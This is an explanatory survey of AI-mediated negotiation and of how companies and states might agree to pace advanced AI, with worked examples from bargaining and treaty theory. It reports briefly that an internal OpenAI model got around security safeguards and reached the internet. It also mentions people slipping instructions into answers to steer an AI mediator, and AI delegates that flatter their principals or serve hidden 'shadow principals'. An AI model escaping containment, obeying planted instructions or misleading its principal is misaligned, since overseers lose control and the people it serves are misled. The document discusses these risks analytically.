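# AI-mediated negotiation and the design of institutions for decisions about advanced AI

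## Who has to agree about advanced AI, and what AI systems could do in the talks

AI-mediated negotiation is the use of artificial intelligence to help people, companies or states reach agreements and keep them. An AI system may collect each side's views and propose terms, bargain for one side, rule on disputes, or check that the parties keep their promises. One use proponents have in mind is negotiating an agreement about AI itself, covering how fast companies may build more capable systems, under what limits, and who decides. Such an agreement also needs institutions (voting rules, treaty terms and ways of checking compliance), whether or not AI takes part in the talks.

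The parties to any agreement on advanced AI include the competing companies that develop it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution that no security incident had prompted. Under an experimental rule he also announced, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. He presented this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.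 OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies acknowledge that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

A company can take such a decision alone, but one company's pause does little to slow the field. Its competitors have to slow down too, and in principle they already agree. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Their endorsements don't settle how much to slow down, for how long, or who checks. Governments are involved too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic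 governments then seek terms with authoritarian ones. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. The publics of all these countries have no seat in talks between executives or heads of state, although they would suffer from a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, and would wait longer for new medicines if progress slowed.

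The usual word for such a slowdown is "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a jurisdiction. Pacing differs from a general halt, which Amodei (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Four obstacles

Hidden information is a familiar difficulty in negotiation. Each party knows things the others do not, such as how capable its unreleased models are and how long a delay it could tolerate. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes how this affects American thinking about China. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet the fear persists that benchmarks miss something or that China has a secret advantage.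 Qian regards much of this fear as ill-informed. She also asked people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. A party that has not worked out its own limit cannot disclose it, even to a mediator it trusts.

Inability to commit is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the parties hid nothing from each other. A party may sincerely promise to hold back and later find that breaking the promise is in its interest. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The signatories also face pressure not to hold back. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President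 Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and he considers them the key to making any commitment verifiable. They would make a breach easier to detect, but someone would still have to impose consequences for it.

All six signatories of the accord are American, so developers in other countries remain outside it. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because beyond that point the projects that have not slowed down pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes how tight this limit is. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow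 American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Restrictions on computing power or on automated research would remove a sizeable part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. On this view, the United States could regulate by itself. The argument is only as sound as its estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, which nobody can observe directly.

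The last obstacle is that the people negotiating may have no right to settle the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should therefore police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies partly concede the point. Amodei writes that society must have a say, and one of his reasons for pacing is to allow time for public deliberation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which goes well beyond a decision about a company's products. Outside the companies, Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands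 an international agreement to slow AI. The movement can campaign for an agreement but has no vote on its terms.

Removing one of these obstacles can leave the others in place. Even if six American companies revealed everything to one another and kept every promise, their agreement would not bind Chinese laboratories or have a public mandate.

### The terms of a bargain

Suppose two AI firms, Alder and Birch, discuss a joint pause in training. Alder wants a long pause to give it time for safety work. A pause of less than two months would idle its machines without letting its staff finish a single study, so it would prefer no pause to one that short. Birch worries about its customers, so it wants a short pause and would accept eight months at most. Two months and eight months are the firms' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept before preferring no deal. Both firms would accept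 any length between these values, which form the range of possible agreement. If Alder needed at least nine months, the range would be empty, and no mediator could find a deal.

Neither firm knows the other's number. They agree that each will report its limit privately to a mediator and that, if the limits overlap, the pause will last for the midpoint. A rule like this, which turns the parties' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments, is called a mechanism. If both firms report honestly, the pause lasts (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 months. But if Alder claims to need at least six months, the midpoint moves to (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, and Alder gains two months by lying. Birch could instead claim a maximum of four and shorten the pause to (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 months. If both firms lie in this way, Alder's reported minimum of six exceeds Birch's reported maximum of four, so the mediator finds no overlap and the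 firms lose a pause they both wanted.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when no party gains by misreporting, and the midpoint rule fails that test. A cruder rule passes it, in which the mediator proposes five months before hearing from either firm and the pause goes ahead if both accept. A false answer then cannot improve the terms, and can only bring about a pause the firm dislikes or block one it wants. But the mediator makes no use of what it could have learned from the firms. If Alder's true minimum were six months, Alder would refuse five, and the firms would miss every deal between six and eight months.

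The arrangement must also meet the participation constraint, which means that every party must expect to do at least as well inside it as outside. A rule that imposed the midpoint even where the limits did not overlap could break this constraint. If Alder's minimum were nine months and Birch's maximum were five, both would have to pause for seven months, which each likes less than no pause, so firms that expected this would not sign up.

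The other obstacles change the same numbers. If Birch thinks a firm outside the deal will use the pause to overtake it, its ceiling may drop from eight months to one, and the range of possible agreement disappears. Doubts about whether Alder will really stop training have a similar effect.

### Roles for AI systems

The research organisation Forethought has made the fullest set of proposals for AI in such talks, in a series of design sketches published in 2026. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six technologies, ordered roughly by how achievable Forethought thinks they are now. In its overview of the series, *design sketches for a more sensible world*, Forethought cautions that it has not ranked the ideas by importance and that it deliberately made them overly specific to make them concrete. The sketches suggest five roles for AI in the talks.

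An AI mediator hears all sides and proposes statements or deals but does not decide. The version for groups of 3 to 300 people reads background material, interviews each participant briefly in private and maps where they agree and disagree. It then asks for more input from the people most likely to change that map, and circulates proposals until one has broad backing. The version for bargaining takes private information from each side and searches for deals that all would think well of, without revealing one side's secrets to the other. This addresses hidden information, and the group version could also help with standing, since it makes consulting more people easier. Forethought considers facilitation fairly feasible. It points to the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements for groups to endorse, but doubts whether current models can accurately map an arbitrary live discussion.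 Participants may also lie to the system, or slip instructions into their answers to steer it. The security needed for high-stakes bargaining does not exist, and Forethought accepts, on the basis of impossibility theorems, that a party's best strategy will sometimes be to mislead the mediator, as Alder did. It aims more modestly for a design in which lying rarely benefits a party, benefits it only a little, or does so only in circumstances that are hard to recognise.

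An AI delegate negotiates for one person or organisation, its principal. It reads the principal's documents, asks about what it is least sure of, and chooses a strategy. It consults the principal on important matters it cannot judge, then presents a proposal and explains what it would take to get more. Delegates also help with hidden information, because a principal can be franker with its own delegate than with a rival. Forethought adds that some delegates might represent whole groups or coalitions, which bears on who has standing, although somebody must still decide who instructs them. The unsolved problem is getting a delegate to serve its principal's real interests rather than the principal's wish for short-term gratification. For example, if a delegate flattered a ministry about the strength of its position, the ministry would enter the talks with the wrong reservation value.

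The arbiter settles disputes after the parties have signed a contract, which addresses their inability to commit to it. Before signing, the parties confirm that the system has read the contract correctly. If a dispute arises, the system collects records, interviews both sides and models how different legal and moral viewpoints would judge the case. Where those viewpoints conflict, it simulates a debate between them, and it then issues a ruling with reasons. It may then release or withhold money the parties placed in escrow. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can ultimately go to court. Forethought thinks that language models can already do basic versions of the reading, fact-finding and reasoning, but that their judgement may be too weak for high stakes. The models also have no good way of handling conflicting digital evidence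 about physical events, and nobody can yet prove that a model is neutral to the standard required. The design also assumes that courts recognise the rulings or that the contract enforces itself. Companies might be able to rely on courts, but no court can compel rival states to comply, so an arbiter between states would depend on whatever they had agreed to deposit beforehand.

A confidential intermediary uses secrets from several parties and releases only an agreed result. In Forethought's example, organisation A wants to prove something to organisation B without opening its files, so the two jointly hire an AI auditor and specify its questions. The auditor reviews all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both organisations the answers, how good its access was, and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions, and the operator deletes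 A's data. Two AI companies could each submit to such an audit and learn whether the other had really stopped training, which would help with both hidden information and commitment. Forethought calls this technologically difficult, because the useful versions need very high reliability. More ambitious versions would also need hardware that both sides can trust to run the right program and leak nothing. One prototype it suggests is a system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, since an organisation with something to hide could show the auditor a fake. Confidential channels also carry a risk of collusion, because rivals could use them to fix prices.

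The monitor does similar checking continuously. In Forethought's sketch for democratic oversight, an institution regularly deposits operational records in a closed environment, where an AI system compares them with the institution's public claims. The system investigates mismatches and alerts human overseers only to serious ones, without handing over the underlying data. This would make it harder to secretly break a promise to pause, and published summaries could give citizens a check on companies they did not elect. Forethought believes AI could already do the core task fairly reliably. Catching an institution that doctors its own records is much harder, false alarms could damage innocent institutions, and wider access to data may require new laws.

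None of these roles brings in a party that refuses to take part. The closest tool Forethought describes is "charter tech", software that reads a draft charter or treaty, models the incentives it creates, forecasts how it might fail and suggests safer wording. Negotiators could use it to look for terms that would make outsiders prefer to join, though the same analysis would help anyone looking for loopholes. The order of Forethought's sketches is also discouraging for diplomacy, with facilitation within a group first and confidential verification between wary parties last. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools later than businesses.

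### Kinds of evidence

Theory gives the firmest results, but they also depend most on assumptions. A proof can establish that no mechanism of a certain type will work, provided that the parties behave as the model assumes. The officials Qian spoke to did not know their own limits, for example, whereas Alder and Birch know theirs to the month. A design shows how the pieces of a system would fit together, and a working prototype shows that some step is technically possible, but neither is evidence that two adversaries would trust the system.

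Experiments with people are the best way to find out whether an AI system causes an improvement, because researchers can randomly assign some groups to use it and compare them with the rest. However, the participants are usually ordinary volunteers with little to lose, so the results may not apply to disputes between governments. Researchers can also simulate a crisis hundreds of times with language models playing the states, which helps them find weak points in a proposed agreement. These simulations measure how the models behave, and the models may only be reproducing what people have written about cabinets rather than acting as a real cabinet would.

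Tools already in use show that real institutions will adopt a system and that people will tolerate it, but they seldom come with a comparison group, so it is hard to say what would have happened without them. Actual negotiations have the right parties and stakes, but each happens once, and the public record is mostly what the participants chose to release. For example, when White House officials met the accord's signatories in December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) repeated the deadlines in the official statement, which were 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Outsiders can learn from these deadlines what the six companies accepted, but not what any of them would have refused, which is what a mediator would most need to know.

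## Why worthwhile deals fail when each side hides what it would accept

A mediator who knew exactly what each party would refuse could use the mathematician John Nash's 1950 formula to choose a deal. The formula's inputs are the possible deals, the value (or "utility") of each deal to each party, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

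Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies four axioms. The parties should not choose a deal if another would make one of them better off without hurting the other. If the parties are in identical positions, they should gain equally. Rescaling one party's utility, as when converting dollars to euros, should not change the deal. Finally, removing deals the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. Economists argue most about this last axiom, because losing attractive options may weaken a party's claim even if nobody would have chosen them.

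The two AI firms, Alder and Birch, would both accept a joint pause of between two and eight months. If every month matters equally, a pause of t months gives Alder a gain of t − 2 and Birch a gain of 8 − t. The product of these gains is largest at five months, the midpoint. If Alder's first months of safety work are instead worth the most, so that its gain is √(t − 2), the product √(t − 2) × (8 − t) is largest at four months. Alder gets a shorter pause because the later months reduce Birch's gain by more than they raise Alder's.

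The formula assumes all these numbers are known, but only Alder knows how quickly its benefits tail off. Alder could lengthen the pause by denying that they tail off, just as it could under the midpoint rule by overstating its minimum.

### The revelation principle

Economists measure the damage from hidden information with a simpler bargain, in which one side pays the other. Suppose Birch is about to start a training run and a government wants to delay it. The delay would cost Birch c and be worth v to the government, both between 0 and 1 (in billions of dollars, say). Each party knows its own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The delay is worthwhile whenever v exceeds c, and any payment between c and v would then leave both parties better off.

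The revelation principle makes it possible to rule out a result for every negotiation procedure without examining each one, whether the parties trade offers for months, hire a mediator or send AI delegates. Any equilibrium of a procedure, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone, can be reproduced by a machine. The machine privately asks each party for its true value, works out what that party would have done in the original equilibrium, and carries out the result. Honesty is an equilibrium with this machine because, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, a party that gained by lying to it would also have gained by changing its behaviour in the original procedure, which would then not have been in equilibrium. So if no machine with an honest equilibrium can produce a certain result that way, no other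 procedure can produce it in equilibrium.

For example, the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a game in which both sides name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, Birch asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the government offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, Birch asks for about 0.52, the government offers about 0.48, and they lose a deal worth 0.2. The equivalent machine would receive the true values, 0.4 and 0.6, and would also produce no deal. Honesty doesn't hurt the parties because the machine adjusts their prices for them.

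### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite used this principle to prove that, without outside money, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, satisfy the participation constraint for parties who already know their own values, and produce a deal exactly when v exceeds c. The proof assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap. The overlap matters because it leaves doubt about whether a worthwhile deal exists. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) points out that if the highest possible cost were below the lowest possible benefit, a fixed price between them would work every time.

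The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it already has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that efficient trade is sometimes possible, provided the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

The Birch example shows where the conflict comes from. To keep the government honest, a mechanism must let the government's expected gain rise with v, at a rate equal to its chance of getting the delay. If the delay happens whenever it is worthwhile, that chance is v, because c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The government's expected gain must therefore be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of v. By the same reasoning, Birch's must be at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Their combined expected gain must then be at least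 1/3. But v exceeds c only half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so the delays create an expected gain of only 1/6, and someone else would have to supply the other 1/6.

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, a sponsor provides that money. The government pays Birch's reported cost, and Birch receives the government's reported benefit. This gives each party the whole gain from the deal, so neither can do better by lying. A party's own report affects whether the deal goes ahead but not the price it faces. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the government pays 0.4, Birch receives 0.6 and the sponsor adds 0.2. Across all possible values, the sponsor's expected bill is 1/6, equal to the entire expected gain from the delays.

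Without a sponsor, the parties must give up some worthwhile deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under the best feasible mechanism, a deal goes ahead only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The gap g = v − c has probability density 1 − g when it is positive, so the expected gain is the integral of g(1 − g). Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/6, the gain if every worthwhile deal went ahead. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives 9/64, about 84% of that. The game in which both sides name a price reaches this maximum in the equilibrium described above. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains. The table compares this mechanism with three others.

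| Rule | The delay goes ahead when | Expected gain created | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, with a sponsor | v is above c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without outside money | v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | v is at least c + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

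The fixed price does well for a rule that needs only a yes or no from each party. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the Birch example, the best possible mediator improves on a fixed price by only nine percentage points. A mediator that charges as much as it can is worse than either. The broker in the last row keeps half of what its deals create, which leaves the parties with a quarter of the available gain. A company selling AI mediation to parties who had no other way to deal with each other would have the same incentive to restrict trade.

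### Why a cleverer mediator does not escape the theorem

An AI mediator is a negotiating procedure, so the revelation principle applies to it however well it listens and drafts. Ausubel and colleagues note that the same limit holds for bargaining over repeated rounds of talks if both sides are equally patient, with delay taking the place of failed deals.

The best mechanism also requires a mediator to let some deals fail after learning that they are worthwhile, which seems perverse. In the price-naming game, the two prices reveal both true values, so with probability 7/32 the parties learn that a worthwhile deal exists and still have to walk away from it. If they expected a mediator to rescue such deals, for example by suggesting a price of 0.5 when the cost is 0.4 and the benefit is 0.6, they would name tougher prices from the start, and larger deals would begin to fail. Software might keep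 to the mechanism's rules better than a human mediator if the parties could inspect it beforehand and neither could change it afterwards.

AI can help by making the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. If a mediator could establish from public data that c was below 0.4 and v above 0.6, a price of 0.5 would always work. Evidence from the parties' own files could do more. The theorem assumes that a party can claim any value it likes, but a firm that can prove its costs has a reason to do so if they are high. The government would then assume that a firm that showed nothing was hiding a low cost, so firms with middling costs would want to prove theirs too. However, much of the cost of a delay is forgone sales and lost position, which are forecasts and can't be found in any file.

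Evidence matters even more when one side's secret affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose only Birch knows how promising its training run is, and that delaying a more promising run costs Birch more and benefits the government more. Say the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, and the benefit is always 1.5 times the cost, so everyone knows that a delay is worthwhile. If the government offers a price p, Birch accepts only when its cost is below p. Its cost then averages p/2, so the government's benefit averages 0.75p, less than it pays. The government would lose on average at any price. A result that Ausubel and colleagues set out implies that no mechanism can produce any trade here unless the benefit is at least twice the cost. An auditor who could judge how promising the run was would make a deal possible.

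### Other ways to change the result

Outside money works, but it is expensive. In the Birch example, the sponsor spends 1/6 to raise the expected gain from 9/64 to 1/6, an improvement of about 0.026. Most of the subsidy makes the parties richer. They could also cheat the sponsor together. If Birch reported a cost of 0 and the government reported a benefit of 1, Birch would collect the maximum payment and the government would pay nothing. Subsidies are more promising when everyone expects the gains to be large. Garratt and Pycia cite a 1991 result by McAfee that efficient trade can then be possible if an uninformed third party covers any imbalance in the payments.

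The parties could also commit to a mechanism before they learn their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier mechanisms, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that produce honest reports and efficient outcomes without a subsidy, but a party that already knows its value may expect to lose by taking part. In the Birch example, each side could cover half of the 1/6 shortfall with an entry fee of 1/12. Before learning its value, each would still expect to come out 1/12 ahead, but a government that later found the delay worthless would want its fee back. AI firms might therefore agree on a rule for pauses more easily before anyone knows who will lead, if they could bind themselves to keep it.

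Whether worthwhile deals fail can also depend on who owns the asset at the start. Suppose a treaty permits one large training run and two firms want it. If one firm owns the permit, the theorem applies and some worthwhile sales fail. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, prove that the problem disappears if the firms own the permit equally and their values come independently from the same distribution. Each firm submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder takes the permit and pays the other the difference between the bids. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a firm with value v does best to bid v²/2. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore bid 0.32 and 0.08. The first would pay 0.24 for a permit it values at 0.8, leaving it with 0.56, compared with the 0.4 its half share was worth. The second would receive 0.24 for a half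 share it values at 0.2.

Shared ownership works because neither firm knows whether it will be the buyer or the seller, and exaggerating the permit's value would help a seller but hurt a buyer. In this two-firm case, efficient trade is possible as long as neither firm owns more than about 79% of the permit. Shared ownership may be useful for new rights that a treaty creates, but it does not apply to a training run that one company already controls.

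The last method is to link many issues. Suppose Birch and the government have to settle 100 similar delays, and both know that Birch's cost is high in about half of them. A rule could allow Birch to claim a high cost exactly 50 times. Every false claim would use up one that Birch needs for a delay that really is expensive. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that rules of this kind come close to full efficiency as the number of linked decisions grows, without outside money. Their result requires many independent decisions of the same type and a shared understanding of how often each value occurs, but negotiations over advanced AI tend to involve a few large issues that have little in common. Even two issues complicate the theory considerably. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents negotiating over two assets, and it needs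 three numbers to describe what each agent privately knows.

### Agreements that need everyone's consent

In an ordinary market, hidden information matters less as more traders join, because each trader faces more competitors and benefits less from misstating what it would accept. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers, the share of the possible gains from trade that is lost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m².

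A public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, has the opposite problem. Imagine 100 countries considering a joint centre to verify limits on AI training. The centre costs 150 units and is worth either 1 or 3 units to each country, with equal probability. Its total value is about 200, so it is almost certainly worth building. Suppose every country must consent and none will pay more than the centre is worth to it, so a country that values it at 1 pays at most 1. A country that values it at 3 can claim to value it at 1, and because one report in 100 hardly affects whether the centre goes ahead, nobody can charge that country much more than 1 either. Contributions come to little more than 100, so the countries do not build the centre.

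Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that if a yes-or-no decision needs unanimous consent and the parties' values are private and independent, the probability of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient answer. The usual remedy is to drop unanimity and let a majority or a government compel people to contribute, but countries have no government above them that could do so.

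### Krier's case for bargaining at scale

The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, people will settle their conflicts efficiently, whoever starts with the legal right. A factory that valued polluting more than its neighbours valued clean air would pay them to accept the smoke. Otherwise the air would stay clean. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could bring the world much closer to this ideal. In his view, governments impose blunt rules because people cannot easily find one another, negotiate terms and enforce them. A personal AI agent given its owner's preferences could do all three continuously. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child might charge diesel trucks for using their street and waive the fee for a neighbour on her way to hospital. The agents of 10,000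 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and set a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions.

Obadia (2026) bases a research programme at the British state agency ARIA on the claim that AI is collapsing these transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. But they also expect new problems, such as congestion and obscure pricing, and consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question. In a simulated marketplace described in Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, giving every customer an AI agent swamped suppliers with messages. The suppliers' response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. The exact figures depend on the simulation's setup, but they illustrate how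 free messages can use up the other side's limited attention.

The impossibility results raise a deeper objection. The parties in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model already bargain without transaction costs, and worthwhile deals still fail because each side gains by hiding what the deal is worth to it. AI agents that eliminated transaction costs would only create the conditions the theorem already assumes. This does not seriously weaken Krier's argument for two-party deals, since capturing 84% of the possible gains would be much better than making no deal. But many of his examples involve whole neighbourhoods, where Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies.

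To deal with holdouts when a developer needs every homeowner's consent, Krier suggests that each owner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners then do best by being honest, because they all receive the same price and exaggerating can only make the deal fail. This is true only for owners whose figures do not affect the price. If everyone must agree, the price has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, who can raise it by asking for more. Setting the price in advance would remove the reason to exaggerate, but many deals would fail. Suppose each owner's true minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer offers each of them 0.9, far above the average of 0.5. The chance that all of them accept is about 35% with ten owners and 0.5% with fifty.

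His further safeguards are stronger. Owners who name extreme prices would pay a regular tax on the amount they claim, and a coalition that blocked a project would compensate everyone who lost from its decision. Both measures discourage exaggeration by making refusal expensive, but this gives up the participation constraint. This is a legitimate way around the theorems, and governments already use it when they tax people or force owners to sell land. However, the bargaining is then no longer fully voluntary, and some authority has to collect the money.

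Unequal starting positions are another concern. Krier accepts that someone must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and calls this a constitutional choice. He would begin with existing legal rights and let democracies revise them. He gives the example of a poor farmer who accepts a low price for the right to pollute because he needs cash. To prevent the rich from just buying better agents, he proposes publicly funded vouchers, and equal votes instead of payments for questions of community values. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he adds that the advantage of a better agent probably levels off, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

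In a reply to the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog, one reader objected that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do, and that a stronger agent could cheat the payment system itself. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may serve "shadow principals", such as developers and advertisers, as well as its user. Such divided loyalties would matter a great deal if citizens relied on an AI company's agent to bargain over limits on that company.

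Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer's result makes the choice of starting rights even more important, because when information is hidden, these rights affect which deals happen as well as who gets rich. At present a company may generally train a model unless a law forbids it, so people who want a pause would have to buy one from the company, and each could leave the others to pay. If the public held the right instead, the company would need everyone's permission, and a few holdouts could block a training run that benefited nearly everybody. In either case, whoever starts with the right tends to keep it, even when a transfer would be worthwhile.

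Krier leaves catastrophic risks to the state rather than to bargaining, because nobody can negotiate with someone who intends to release a pathogen. He relies on courts to enforce the agents' contracts, and he concedes that a government can break its own promises, since no outside authority enforces them. He mentions disputes between states only as something agents might "perhaps one day" help with. An agreement between rival governments to limit AI would have to work without the courts that his scheme depends on.

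## Agreements to limit AI that states would join and keep

Without courts to compel them, rival governments will keep an agreement only if it is self-enforcing, meaning each prefers keeping it to breaking it.

### Commitment problems

In a 1995 article on the causes of war, the political scientist James Fearon explained how an inability to commit can prevent a deal that both sides want. Fighting is wasteful, so there is normally a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason states fight anyway is that the balance of power between them is about to shift, and the state growing stronger cannot commit to not using its strength later.

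Suppose two states, West and East, dispute a territory that will yield revenue of 1 this year and 1 next year. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps all the revenue from then on. West would win a war today with probability 0.8, but East is arming quickly, and by next year West's chance will fall to 0.2. If West attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5, and East can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would do better if they split the revenue each year, with 0.8 going to West and 0.2 to East, for totals of 1.6 and 0.4.

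The deal fails because East could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war in the second year, so it would then demand at least that much and leave West with no more than 0.3. Even if East handed over all of this year's revenue, West would end up with at most 1.3, so West attacks. Neither state has hidden anything or made a mistake. East would willingly commit to the original terms, but it has no way to. A country that leads in AI and agrees to pause is in West's position if its rival can use the pause to catch up.

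### How many countries would join

The economist Scott Barrett studied what makes environmental treaties self-enforcing. Members have to prefer complying to cheating, and because nobody can force a country to sign, countries also have to prefer joining to staying out. Barrett found that the need to attract members often keeps treaties small or weak, because a country that stays out still benefits from everyone else's efforts.

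In a simple model, ten countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development. A country that does so loses 1, but the added safety is worth 0.3 to every country, including itself. No country restrains itself alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.3. If all ten do it, each has a net gain of 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

Suppose each country can choose whether to join an agreement whose members do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would not restrain themselves, because each would gain only 0.9 from their joint restraint and give up 1. With four members, each would gain 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2, so they would restrain themselves.

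| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 2.7 |

The agreement is stable with four members. If one of them left, the other three would abandon the agreement and the country that left would get nothing. In any larger agreement, the remaining members would carry on after a departure, so a member would gain by leaving. The four-member agreement creates a total gain of 8, compared with 20 under full cooperation. Nine-tenths of that gain of 8 goes to the six countries that do nothing.

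A minimum-participation clause is meant to remove the advantage of staying out. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, could take effect only after at least 55 countries producing 55% of emissions had joined. If the AI agreement requires all ten countries, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 2.7, because there is no agreement to benefit from, so it joins and gets 2.

The clause works only if countries believe the threat to drop the agreement. Suppose nine have ratified and the tenth refuses. Under the clause, the nine would have to abandon restraint and get nothing, but they could sign a new agreement without the tenth and get 1.7 each. If the tenth expects this, it refuses. The threat is fully believable only if the remaining countries would be worse off continuing, which in this example means three or fewer remain. A clause requiring four members is therefore credible,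 but four countries would have joined without it.

The example assumes that each country's restraint adds the same amount of safety, which is roughly true of cuts in emissions. Dangerous AI may be different, because a single unrestrained developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. If restraint by nine countries were worthless without the tenth, the nine would give up when the tenth refused to join, so the threat to do so would be believable. But a country that did not share the others' fears could demand large concessions for joining.

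Members can also penalize countries for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did by restricting trade with non-members. In the ten-country example, a country that leaves a large agreement saves 1 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 0.7. It would stay if leaving also meant losing access to something worth more than 0.7. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions where these benefits are not enough. AI chips are a suitable benefit to withhold from non-members because only a few companies can make them, but members would have to give up sales to outsiders.

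### Gan's model of a joint pause

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so an agreement could begin with two members. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026, the Texas A&M University economist Gan asks how long a pause between two such countries could hold.

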